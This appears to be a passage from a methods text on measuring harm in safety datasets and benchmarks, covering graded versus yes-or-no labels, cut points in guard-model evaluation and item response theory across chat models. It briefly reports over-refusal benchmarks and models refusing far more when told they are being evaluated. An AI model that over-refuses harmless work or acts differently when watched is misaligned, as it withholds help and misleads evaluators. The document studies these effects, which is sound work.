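When the CCFI falls in the ambiguous band, it's useful to check whether the data could have given a clear answer. RTaxometrics can simulate data with a chosen structure, sample size, group separation and number of grades. In the constructed example, the researcher simulates 200 continuous and 200 categorical datasets. The average CCFI is below 0.40 for 81% of the continuous datasets but above 0.60 for only 44% of the categorical ones, so the study would have missed a real taxon more often than not. The worst response to an ambiguous CCFI would be to drop an indicator or change the settings until it leaves the band.

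Irregular curves can still give an unambiguous result. One of Ruscio and Wang's artificial datasets was a skewed continuum with six grades. Its MAMBAC curve was wavy and its L-Mode curve lumpy, and neither looked much like a textbook example. But the simulated comparison curves were just as irregular, and the average CCFI of 0.33 correctly favored a dimension.

The next step for the forum is to improve the indicators. If 60% of the variation within each group comes from disagreement between annotators, using six annotators per question instead of three halves that share, which removes 30% of the total variation. This raises a separation of 1.6 to 1.6 / √0.7, or about 1.9. The researcher collects these ratings for 1,000 new messages so that chance patterns in the first sample don't affect the second test.

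This time the CCFIs are 0.35 for MAMBAC, 0.41 for MAXEIG and 0.33 for L-Mode, averaging 0.36. The continuum model fits better than the factor mixture by 14 BIC points and better than the two-class model by far more, so the researcher concludes that the variation is dimensional. Among the 200 highest-scoring messages, recipients blocked the sender after 58% of those in the lower half and 79% of those in the upper half. A taxon with mild and severe members could produce the same difference, so it doesn't strengthen the case for a dimension, but it does mean that the messages a moderator would label "threat" differ in ways that matter to recipients.

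If the second round had also been ambiguous, the researcher should have reported the result as ambiguous and published every annotator's original grades. Someone with a larger sample could then combine the data and try again, which wouldn't be possible if the forum had kept only a yes-or-no label.

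## What is lost when a classifier is trained on yes-or-no labels for a graded quality?

Suppose the forum's operators accept that threat varies by degree and want a classifier that finds threatening messages. They can train it on annotators' grades or on yes-or-no labels that mark the most threatening tenth of messages. Yes-or-no labels are quicker to collect, but each contains less information, so the operators will need more of them. A classifier trained on them also learns how likely a message is to be in that top tenth, rather than how threatening it is. Collecting more labels makes up for the lost information, but it does much less to turn that likelihood into a measure of threat.

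### The price in extra labels

Let X be harm severity, with a bell curve that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let L be a label that is 1 above the cut point and 0 below it, and let p be the share of texts above the cut point. Then:

- covariance of X and L = h, the height of the bell curve at the cut point
- standard deviation of L = √(p(1 − p))
- correlation of X and L = h / √(p(1 − p))

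If severity is normally distributed, its correlation with a yes-or-no label is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut point divided by the label's standard deviation. This is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.80 when the cut point is at the median, and 0.176 / 0.3 = 0.59 when 10% of texts are positive. If a feature of a text, such as its number of violent verbs, rises in a straight line with severity, its correlation with the label is its correlation with severity multiplied by this factor. A feature that correlates at 0.30 with severity will therefore correlate at 0.24 with a label that marks the top half of texts and at 0.18 with one that marks the top tenth.

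When a weak correlation is halved, measuring it equally well takes four times as many labels, because the number needed is proportional to one over the square of the correlation.

| Label | Share of the correlation kept | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact severity | 1.00 | 1.0 times |
| Five equal groups | 0.95 | 1.1 times |
| Three equal groups | 0.89 | 1.3 times |
| Top 50% marked | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
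| Top 10% marked | 0.59 | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% marked | 0.47 | 4.5 times |
| Top 1% marked | 0.27 | 13.9 times |

Sorting a graded quality into five groups is equivalent to asking four yes-or-no questions with different cut points, and it loses very little information. When yes-or-no labels lose more, the cause is the use of a single cut point, especially one far from the middle, rather than the yes-or-no format itself.

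In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) simulated 50 cases in which two variables had a statistically significant correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03). When they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). They calculate that a median split reduces the chance of detecting a real relationship by as much as discarding 18 of the 50 cases would.

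A noisy grade contains more information than the same grade cut in two. MacCallum and colleagues tested this for psychological scales by simulating a measure with a reliability of 0.80 and splitting it at the median. Its reliability fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score. This is evidence against the argument, sometimes made for yes-or-no labels, that annotators can't grade reliably but can at least tell high from low. The argument could still hold if asking for grades made annotators more careless, which the simulation doesn't cover.

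### How far to trust these figures

The figures in the table are based on a bell curve. MacCallum and colleagues say that only extreme skew would change them much, and that such skew is probably rare in social science. It may be common in harmful text, where most messages are harmless and a few are terrible. If severity follows the exponential curve from the earlier 1,000-text example, marking the top 10% keeps 0.77 of the correlation instead of 0.59, and the operators need 1.7 times as many labels instead of 2.9. A cut point in a long tail reduces the correlation less because it separates the few extreme texts from everything else. Marking the top half, however, requires 2.1 times as many labels instead of 1.6.

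The figures also depend on each feature being only weakly related to severity. With a correlation of 0.9, a median split reduces the ratio of explained to unexplained variation by a factor of 4.0, compared with about 1.6 for a weak correlation. In a comment published in Gelman's *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea* (2015), the psychologist Gary McClelland strongly advises engineers against comparing only high and low groups in an industrial process, where correlations tend to be very high and the loss of efficiency would be extreme. Single words are weak predictors of harm, but a modern language model combines them into a strong one, so the table may understate the loss for a good classifier.

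If severity follows a bell curve, a researcher can correct the shrunken correlation by dividing the observed 0.18 by 0.59, which gives back the original 0.30. A probit model makes the same correction for many features at once. It assumes that a text's features and some bell-shaped error add up to a total, and that annotators mark the text when the total passes the cut point. If those assumptions hold, the model's estimates approach the right values as labels accumulate, but with weak features it needs the same 1.6, 2.9 or 4.5 times as many labels as a model trained on exact severity.

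The assumed curve is hard to check with only one yes-or-no label per text. The model also measures severity in units of the annotators' inconsistency. If annotators were perfectly consistent, the labels would show which side of the line each text is on but not how far it is from that line, much as unanimous choices between two answers don't show how strong the preference is.

### A mild violation and a grave one

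Suppose the forum forbids insults and threats. One message calls the recipient an idiot. Another gives the recipient's home address and threatens to kill them there. Both clearly break the rules, so annotators mark both, and a classifier trained on those labels gives both a score near 1. The classifier has learned its task correctly, because the score estimates the probability that an annotator would mark the message.

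The ranking can even put a mild insult above a possible threat. "I know when your daughter leaves school" might be a threat or an innocent remark between relatives, so annotators disagree and the message scores 0.7. "Idiot" scores higher, so a moderator who works through the queue from the highest score down will read it first.

In theory, enough labels would reveal some differences in severity among plain violations. In the earlier example, the annotators' thresholds average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. These annotators would pass a text of severity 2.5 as acceptable about once in 740 labels and a text of severity 3 about once in 31,600, and the classifier would have to learn the difference in severity from those rare passes. If annotators also click the wrong button just 1% of the time, they mark both texts as violations about 99% of the time, and the difference practically disappears.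 A single grade from 0 to 4 could record it, provided the scale has separate grades for bad and very bad.

### Coin flips near the line

Yes-or-no labels have the opposite problem near the cut point, where they make small differences look large. Two almost identical messages of borderline severity may get opposite labels because different people read them, or because the same person read them on different days.

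When a classifier correctly scores a borderline text at 0.5, training on a "yes" label still pushes the score up, and a "no" pushes it down just as hard. Over many similar texts the pushes cancel out, so the classifier needs more labels, but its scores are not necessarily biased. But a large model trained on few borderline examples can learn an accidental difference, such as a misspelling that happened to occur in the text marked "yes". A middle grade avoids this because the training target then matches the correct score.

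Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *SafeAtlas-VL* that this noise is uneven. They ran three guard models on two existing datasets of requests and answers about images, sorted the items into five levels by the guards' verdicts, and compared the levels with the datasets' yes-or-no labels. Only 2.7% of the requests that all three guards rated safe were labelled unsafe in the datasets, compared with 96.5% of those that all three rated unsafe. At the middle level the labels were split roughly evenly, with 55.8% of requests and 48.5% of answers labelled unsafe.

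### What psychologists gained by keeping grades

The best general evidence on how much is lost in practice comes from psychiatry. Markon and colleagues (2011) combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*. They estimate that using a continuous measure instead of a discrete one raises reliability by 15% and validity (how strongly a measure relates to the things it should relate to) by 37%. They found little sign of exceptions among disorders or types of sample. For effects of typical size, the gain in validity nearly halves the number of participants a study needs.

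A gain of 37% is about what the bell-curve formula gives when a quarter of cases are positive, so theory and data agree reasonably well. But the result doesn't prove that mental disorders are continua. A graded score can also outperform a yes-or-no one when there are two real groups, because it shows how confidently each person can be assigned to one of them. The result is evidence about the format of the label, and it concerns people rather than texts.

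### The case for median splits

Despite these drawbacks, splitting is popular. MacCallum and colleagues found it in 110 of 958 articles in three leading psychology journals, and only a fifth of those articles gave a reason. Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) offered a proper defence in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*. They argue that differences between groups are easy to explain, and that a researcher can make up for the lost power by collecting a larger sample. A tendency to produce effects that don't exist would, in their view, rule out median splits.

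Splitting graded predictors into two categories can make a useless predictor look significant. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 100 cases with two predictors that correlated at 0.50, only one of which had any effect of its own. In an ordinary regression, only that predictor was significant. After they split both predictors at the median, the other one also became significant (p = 0.02), because it still carried some of the information that the split had removed from the first.

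Iacobucci and colleagues reply that such results depend on correlated predictors, and that the best-known example used just 16 cases and unrealistically high correlations. They ran simulations with 375 combinations of sample size and correlation, and concluded that splitting one measured variable is legitimate if the other variable is an experimental treatment, since random assignment keeps the two unrelated.

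Two teams objected in the same journal. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false-positive consumer psychology*, reported technical errors in the simulations. Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015), in *A Researcher's Guide to Regression, Discretization, and Median Splits of Continuous Variables*, argued that even where the defenders' assumptions hold, regression on the original variable avoids many drawbacks of median splits. In *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci and colleagues answered that neither reply had weakened their main finding about uncorrelated predictors.

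They seem to be right about that narrow point, but it isn't a reason to split. They are also too relaxed in claiming that lost power poses no risk to science. In MacCallum and colleagues' example, a median split lowers the chance of detecting a real effect from 84% to 63%. If researchers tested 100 real effects and 100 imaginary ones at the usual 5% level, they would then report 63 real effects instead of 84, along with the same five false ones, so the false share of their findings would rise from 5.6% to 7.4%.

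In *Beyond the median split*, Gelman suggests dividing a variable into three parts if a researcher wants simple groups. This fits the table above, where three equal groups need 1.3 times as many labels and two need 1.6. McClelland thinks even a three-way split is a mistake.

For safety classifiers, lost efficiency matters more than false effects, because the false effects came from splitting predictors, and a developer who collects yes-or-no labels splits the outcome. False effects become a risk when researchers use such labels as predictors. If insults drive readers away and swearing doesn't, but the two tend to occur together, researchers who use yes-or-no labels for both could wrongly blame the swearing.

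### Guard models trained on five levels

Wang and colleagues built one of the largest graded safety datasets, with 1.5 million training examples covering images, requests about images, and answers. For requests and answers, their three guard models can give 12 combinations of verdicts, which the researchers grouped into five levels from "safe core" to "unsafe core". They then trained their own guard model, SafeAtlas Guard, with ordinal regression, the method Afsharrad and colleagues used for graded preferences.

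The model estimates the chance of each level, and the average level is rescaled to a score from 0 to 100. If the model gives levels 2 to 5 chances of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the average is 3.9 and the score is 72.5. The researchers also smoothed the training labels. An example at level 3 counts as 53% level 3, 22% each of levels 2 and 4, and about 2% each of levels 1 and 5, so the training penalizes the model less for confusing neighboring levels than distant ones.

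They compared five versions on 11 existing tests with yes-or-no answers. The ranges cover three sizes of model.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the two extreme levels, as safe or unsafe | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five levels as separate labels | 77.9–78.7 |
| Same, with a score calculated from the five labels' probabilities | 79.6–80.9 |
| Five ordered levels | 79.8–80.9 |
| Five ordered levels, smoothed | 80.4–81.2 |

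Keeping the middle levels produced a gain of ten points, but the comparison can't separate the effect of grading borderline examples from the effect of including them. The yes-or-no version discarded the three middle levels instead of splitting the five levels in two, so it was trained on fewer examples, none of them disputed. The result does show that a guard model needs borderline examples. A fairer comparison would have kept every example and labeled levels 3 to 5 unsafe.

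Lost efficiency probably explains little of the gap. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the gains began to level off between half the dataset and all of it. A median split has roughly the same effect as losing a third of the labels, which should make little difference with so many examples. The smaller advantage of the versions with scores may also come partly from choosing a separate cut point for each test, since these ranged from 20 to 65.

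The five levels don't measure severity directly, either. "Unsafe core" means that all three guards called something unsafe, so the insult and the death threat would both belong there. When two items' final scores differed by 50 points or more, human annotators judged the higher-scoring one riskier 96.6% of the time, compared with 34.4% for gaps under 5 points. But most pairs that far apart consist of a clearly safe item and a clearly unsafe one, where certainty and severity go together. Annotators judged about a third of pairs from the same level to differ in risk, so the levels don't capture some of the differences people see.

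The trained model matched human judgments better than its training labels did. On 600 examples that five people graded, the original labels matched the most common human grade 52.5% of the time, and the model matched it 59.8% of the time. One would expect this if the training labels contain a lot of random error that averages out over many similar examples.

### Expected severity

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guard models for Southeast Asian languages, comes closer to labeling severity itself. A language model judged each text ten times, each time choosing one of five grades from "safe" (0) to "harmful" (1). The average of the ten grades is the text's expected severity. For example, six grades of 0.75 and four of 0.5 give 0.65.

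The researchers then converted this number back into three labels, with "sensitive" running from 0.33 to 0.66 and "harmful" above that. The text at 0.65 is "sensitive", but changing one of its grades from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise its score to 0.675 and make it "harmful". Expected severity also combines how harmful a text is with how uncertain that judgment is. Ten judgments of "sensitive" average 0.5, and so do five of "safe" and five of "harmful", although the first text is probably moderate and the second may be either harmless or dangerous. Keeping all ten grades would preserve this difference.

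Averaging the labeling model's judgments made its scores better at separating harmful from harmless texts. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for perfect separation, rose from 79.8 with one judgment to 82.7 with ten for prompts, and from 70.6 to 72.7 for answers. But this compares ways of producing labels, and the team didn't train a version of SEA-Guard on yes-or-no labels to compare with the final model.

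Tasawong and colleagues also compared guard models' estimated probability of harm with people's severity ratings. For Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, the probabilities overlapped substantially for texts of low, medium and high severity. SEA-Guard separated the three groups more clearly, though it also had trouble distinguishing the middle one. One would expect this overlap from models that learned to estimate the probability of harm rather than its severity. However, the test texts were about Southeast Asian cultures, which SEA-Guard's training covered and the other models' training mostly didn't, so its advantage may come from cultural knowledge.

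### Does the order of the grades matter?

The hate speech corpus gives reason for caution about ordered models. Kennedy and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a comment's continuous hate speech score in three ways. One predicted the score directly. Another predicted the answers to the ten items as ordered grades and converted them to a score with the Rasch model. The third did the same but treated the grades as unrelated categories, as if "agree" were no closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree".

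| Prediction method | Correlation with the hate speech score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Score directly | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| Items as ordered grades | 0.841 | 0.858 |
| Items as unordered categories | 0.843 | 0.849 |

The differences are tiny, and the method that ignored the order of the grades came out slightly ahead. All three methods used grades, so this result doesn't mean that grades are useless. With around 50,000 comments, the network could apparently learn from the data which grades resemble each other, and the Rasch model restored their order at the end. The pattern is almost the same in SafeAtlas-VL, where a score calculated from five unordered labels did about as well as a model with the order built in, and only smoothing the labels added a little more. Developers probably gain more from collecting grades than from choosing a special method to train on them.

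Kennedy and colleagues also compared their hate speech score with a toxicity score from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, and found a correlation of only 0.655. Yes-or-no labels may not explain the low correlation, because Jigsaw also trained its model on different comments and for a different construct. Nobody trained a yes-or-no model on the hate speech corpus for comparison.

That missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could train the same network twice on the same comments, once with the grades and once with the grades cut at a single point, and repeat both several times, since the yes-or-no version can do better by chance. In MacCallum and colleagues' simulations with 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.10, splitting a variable raised the measured correlation in 41% of samples. The two networks might do about equally well at separating hateful comments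 from the rest. The grades should help most in ranking the hateful comments by how bad they are, which tests with yes-or-no answers can't measure.

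## How do cut points and pass-or-fail scores change evaluation results?

Suppose a guard model ranks a large set of messages by severity without a single mistake. Severity follows a bell curve, and the guard flags every message above the average, or 50% of them. The annotators who labeled the benchmark were more lenient and marked only the 15.9% of messages that lie at least one standard deviation above the average. The guard catches every message they marked, so its recall is 1. But only 15.9 of every 50 messages it flags are unsafe by the benchmark's standard, so its precision is 0.32. F1 combines the two:

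F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48

The guard scores 0.48 only because its developers and the annotators chose different cut points. With the annotators' cut point, it would score 1.00. A reader who saw only the 0.48 could mistake the guard for a bad classifier.

### Comparing guard models across benchmarks

When the ranking is perfect, F1 depends only on the share of messages the guard flags and the share the benchmark labels unsafe. It equals twice the smaller share divided by their sum. The table gives the F1 of a perfect ranking at four cut points, each expressed in standard deviations above the average.

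| Guard's cut point | Share flagged | Benchmark cut at 0 | Benchmark cut at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.24 | 0.59 |

With the right cut point for each benchmark, this guard would have an F1 of 1.00 on both, but no single cut point gives it an average above 0.74. A guard whose scores correlate at only 0.8 with severity would have an F1 of 0.62 on the second benchmark if it flagged the same share of messages as the annotators there. A leaderboard would place this worse guard well ahead of the first one with its cut point set at the average, even though the first one ranks messages perfectly.

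One fix is to choose a cut point for each benchmark, using a separate sample of its labeled texts. Choosing it on the test texts makes the score somewhat too high, and comparisons are unfair if only some guards have their cut points tuned. Developers can also report a measure that covers all cut points, such as the area under the precision-recall curve. That measure helps a company that plans to set its own cut point, but a company that will use the guard as delivered needs to know how the default performs. A cut point can be adjusted only if the guard returns a continuous score, as Wang and colleagues' SafeAtlas Guard does, rather than just "safe" or "unsafe".

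*FlexGuard* (2026) tests guard models against stricter and looser standards of harm. When the standard for prompts moved from strict to loose, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 19.2%. The paper's own guard, which gives a continuous risk score and uses calibrated cut points, had the best average and worst-case results. It beat the strongest competitor by 5.85% on prompts and 9.64% on answers. Some of that lead may come from calibration rather than a better ranking of the texts.

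### The strict and loose modes of Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard's two modes, which count "controversial" texts as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose), act as two cut points. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing guard, reports the average F1 across languages for three sizes of Qwen3Guard:

| Size of Qwen3Guard | Loose mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| 4 billion | 86.8 | 79.6 |
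| 8 billion | 87.1 | 78.9 |

Bigger models do better in loose mode but slightly worse in strict mode, so a researcher who tested only strict mode might conclude that the extra parameters did not help. The largest model also beats ShieldGemma (86.0) and WildGuard (80.1) in loose mode but loses to both in strict mode.

Strict mode can also score higher than loose mode. On one test in the Qwen Team's report, the middle-sized model scored 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. The team's averages use the better mode's score on each benchmark. That seems reasonable for users who already know which mode matches their policy, but it makes the averages too high for anyone who has to pick one mode for everything.

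The scores in *FlexGuard* give an idea of how generous. For the largest Qwen3Guard, they cover one group of five public benchmarks and another of six:

| Mode | Average on five benchmarks | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Always strict | 79.7 | 87.4 |
| Always loose | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Better mode on each benchmark | 85.7 | 88.2 |

Choosing the better mode adds 6.0 points on the first group for a user who would have stayed in strict mode, but only 1.7 for one who would have stayed in loose mode. The choice hardly matters on the second group, presumably because few texts are controversial or because the benchmarks divide them more evenly.

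Two modes are also a crude substitute for a scale, because switching modes reclassifies all the controversial texts together. A forum can't use either mode to allow frank questions about drugs while blocking mild threats.

### What a failure rate leaves out

Evaluations of chatbots usually report how often a model gives an unsafe answer. Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 dangerous requests. The first gives 50 unsafe answers, all vague hints available in any library. The second gives 40, but ten of these are complete instructions. The second has a lower failure rate (4% versus 5%), but most people would rather release the first.

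*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in August, measured both rate and severity. It compared two ways of training a chatbot. Refusal training teaches the chatbot either to comply with a request or to refuse. Safe-completion training lets it give a partial answer, such as general information without the operational details. Safe-completion training rewards each answer with its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and minor violations get middle safety scores.

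The team made two comparisons. The first was a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training. The second compared two released models, o3 (refusal training) and GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training), which also differ in many other ways. The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every prompt four times. A language model labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and a language model then graded the harmfulness of the answers as negligible, low, moderate or high.

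In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training slightly raised the failure rate on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild, because unsafe answers to malicious requests became less severe overall, a change that a failure rate doesn't measure. The reward could plausibly produce this pattern. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets 0.6, so a small safety violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer more helpful, but a grave one can't.

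The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological weapons. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model could lower this share by adding mild failures without reducing the number of grave ones, but GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers in total, so its rate of moderate and high harm per prompt was at least 65% lower than o3's.

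People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. For the main comparison, the researchers split this scale between borderline unsafe and borderline safe.

| Comparison | Answers on the unsafe half of the scale | Fall in that share | Fall in answers rated clearly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 13% to 10% | About a quarter | 33% |
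| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 15% to 10% | About a third | 50% |

In both comparisons, the worst answers declined more than the yes-or-no score suggests. Outside raters found this, which is somewhat reassuring because OpenAI was grading its own products with its own model.

The four harm grades combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, so a very likely moderate harm gets the same "high" grade as a catastrophe. Google's filter scores probability and severity separately, which keeps information that is lost in the combined grades.

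### A toxicity score put to other uses

In the bell-curve example, moving the cut point fully restored the F1 because the guard and the annotators were measuring the same quality. If they measure different qualities, no cut point will help. For example, Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that compared scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity service, with human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33.

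Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Setting aside 18 critiques, they sorted the rest by what the researchers did with it:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison point for other toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, incivility or the safety of a language model without acknowledging that these differ from toxicity. A polite argument for expelling a minority can be hateful, and friends can insult each other without any hate. When a threshold seems wrong for hate speech, the problem may be that the score measures something else.

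Labeling text as toxic above a fixed score, such as 0.7, also made results sensitive to changes in the scoring service, which Google's Jigsaw unit retrained without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number labeled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed, even though the prompts and models were the same.

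The same service sometimes filtered a model's training data, supplied labels for further training and then graded the result. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A model that had learned to avoid only the English insult would pass if the grader also underrated the Hindi one. A different threshold wouldn't expose the problem, but human ratings or an independent classifier might.

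Perspective's history also weakens the case for using readers' departures from a discussion as an outside criterion for toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic comments evidently repel some readers and hold the attention of others, so whether someone leaves may depend as much on the reader as on the comments.

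### What do safety benchmarks measure in models?

Pass-or-fail results can also provide evidence about the models themselves, with each model as a case and each prompt as an item. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected results for 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted a two-parameter latent trait model to each benchmark, which gave every language model one ability score per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the scores of the 134 models with complete data.

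| Number of factors | Share of the variance explained |
|---|---|
| One | 47% |
| Two | 69% |
| Three | 77% |

The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65. The evidence for a second factor is much stronger than for a third. Some of their criteria supported only two factors, and the researchers are confident only that there are at least two.

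The first factor looks a lot like a cut point, because models seem to differ on it mostly in how readily they refuse, much as human and AI raters differ in their thresholds. Two of its benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlated with scores on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77. If models differed mainly in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart, the better ones would do well on all three benchmarks.

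Averaging such benchmarks partly cancels out what they measure, because some reward refusing and others reward answering. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on two of the three and zero on the third, for an average of 67%, while a model that answers everything averages 33%. The first looks twice as safe, but neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding another benchmark of harmful requests would change the averages to 75% and 25% without any change in the models.

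A benchmark measures a model together with its instructions, because instructions can change how strictly the model refuses. Researchers told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When applied to every prompt, this instruction raised the median model's HarmBench ability by 1.69 on the log-odds scale. For an item of average sharpness (a = 1), that increases the chance of refusing from 50% to 84%.

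### More than one dimension in HarmBench

A single benchmark can also combine several qualities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit published in October 2026, examined HarmBench results for 81 models. HarmBench has three types of items: direct requests for harmful help, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The auditors fitted latent trait models to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%. They measured the errors with log-loss, the average of −log(probability given to what happened), so lower is better.

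| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one per type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The last column is exp(−log-loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the observed outcomes. Three dimensions did better than the best single dimension in all five random splits of the data, which is good evidence against one dimension. Seven were barely better than three, so the audit can't determine the exact number.

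Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends partly on whether it memorized them, which has little to do with refusing to help a criminal. Without the copyright items, two dimensions still do better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. These figures come from different splits than the table's, so the comparison is inexact, but one dimension evidently does much better without the copyright items.

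Mixing the item types also created apparent differences between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, 13 items favored one company's models over the other's. When the auditors matched models separately on each type, only one such item remained. This doesn't prove the companies' models behave alike, because matching on separate ability scores can hide real differences.

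The audit and the multilingual study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, both converted five-point grades to pass or fail. In the audit, an answer passed only if two AI judges both gave it the top grade. In the multilingual study, a single AI judge graded answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe refusal), and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. An answer graded one step below the top would therefore fail in the audit and pass in the multilingual study.

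The auditors reduced the grades to pass or fail because they worried that 81 models were too few to estimate several thresholds for each of 398 items. The multilingual team did so because it found that most grades were at the extremes and that a graded model gave the same ranking. The concentration at the extremes might suggest that harmful answers are nearly all-or-nothing, but it may also reflect refusal training, which teaches models to either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training should produce more answers in between, so pass-or-fail scores would then discard more information.

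### Why the studies disagree about the number of dimensions

The multilingual study covered 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of five developers' models, and concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional. The strongest factor was 7.37 times as large as the second on MultiJail, but only 3.31 times as large on a second dataset, XSafety, just above the team's minimum of 3. The configurations also came from only 16 base models run at different sampling settings, so they were less varied than 61 separate models would be.

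This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. MultiJail consists of requests meant to be harmful, so it measures refusal across many topics. It doesn't test truthfulness or helpfulness on harmless requests, so the dimensions that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found are unlikely to appear in its scores. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, combined ten safety benchmarks with six reasoning benchmarks and found two dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Some of the safety benchmarks tracked reasoning instead. For example, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at almost zero with safety.

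| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | 61 configurations | Harmful requests in ten languages | Mainly one |
| *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* | 81 | HarmBench, including copyright | More than one |
| Ai2 | 100 | Ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks | Two |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness | At least two |

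The number of dimensions depends partly on which tests are used. A developer who adds a privacy benchmark may find a new dimension even though no model has changed.

### Do models come in kinds?

None of the four studies tested whether models form separate kinds. All four assumed that models vary by degree and estimated in how many respects. A taxometric analysis could test for separate kinds, but it would need more models. The full set of 192 is below the recommended minimum of 300 cases, and only 134 had complete data. The models are also far from independent, since five developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai) supplied 100 of the 192, often with several versions of the same model. If scores correlate at 0.3 among models from the same developer, the correction for near-duplicate texts, adjusted for the unequal number of models per developer, leaves the equivalent of fewer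 than 40 independent models.

Adding more versions of the same models would hardly help, and could create false groups. If a developer releases 30 versions with nearly the same safety training, their scores will form a cluster. That cluster would reflect a real similarity in training, but also one company's release schedule. The most plausible true divide is between models with and without safety training, and it is mostly missing from these data because the researchers tested chat models and not base models.

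### Does item response theory work with so few models?

Item response theory comes from human testing, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks instead have thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues studied the effects of this difference in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (July 2026). They simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using realistic item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values.

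The traditional methods sometimes couldn't handle so many items. The faster ones could, but they gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models was small or unusually distributed. Jiang and colleagues note that the distribution of models' abilities may be skewed or clustered, or have several peaks. Standard software assumes a bell curve, which a researcher looking for categories shouldn't take for granted.

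In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a statistical model with two parameters per item did not converge when fitted to results from only 15 language models. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, whereas most values normally lie between −3 and 3. A simpler model with one parameter per item worked and preserved the original ranking.

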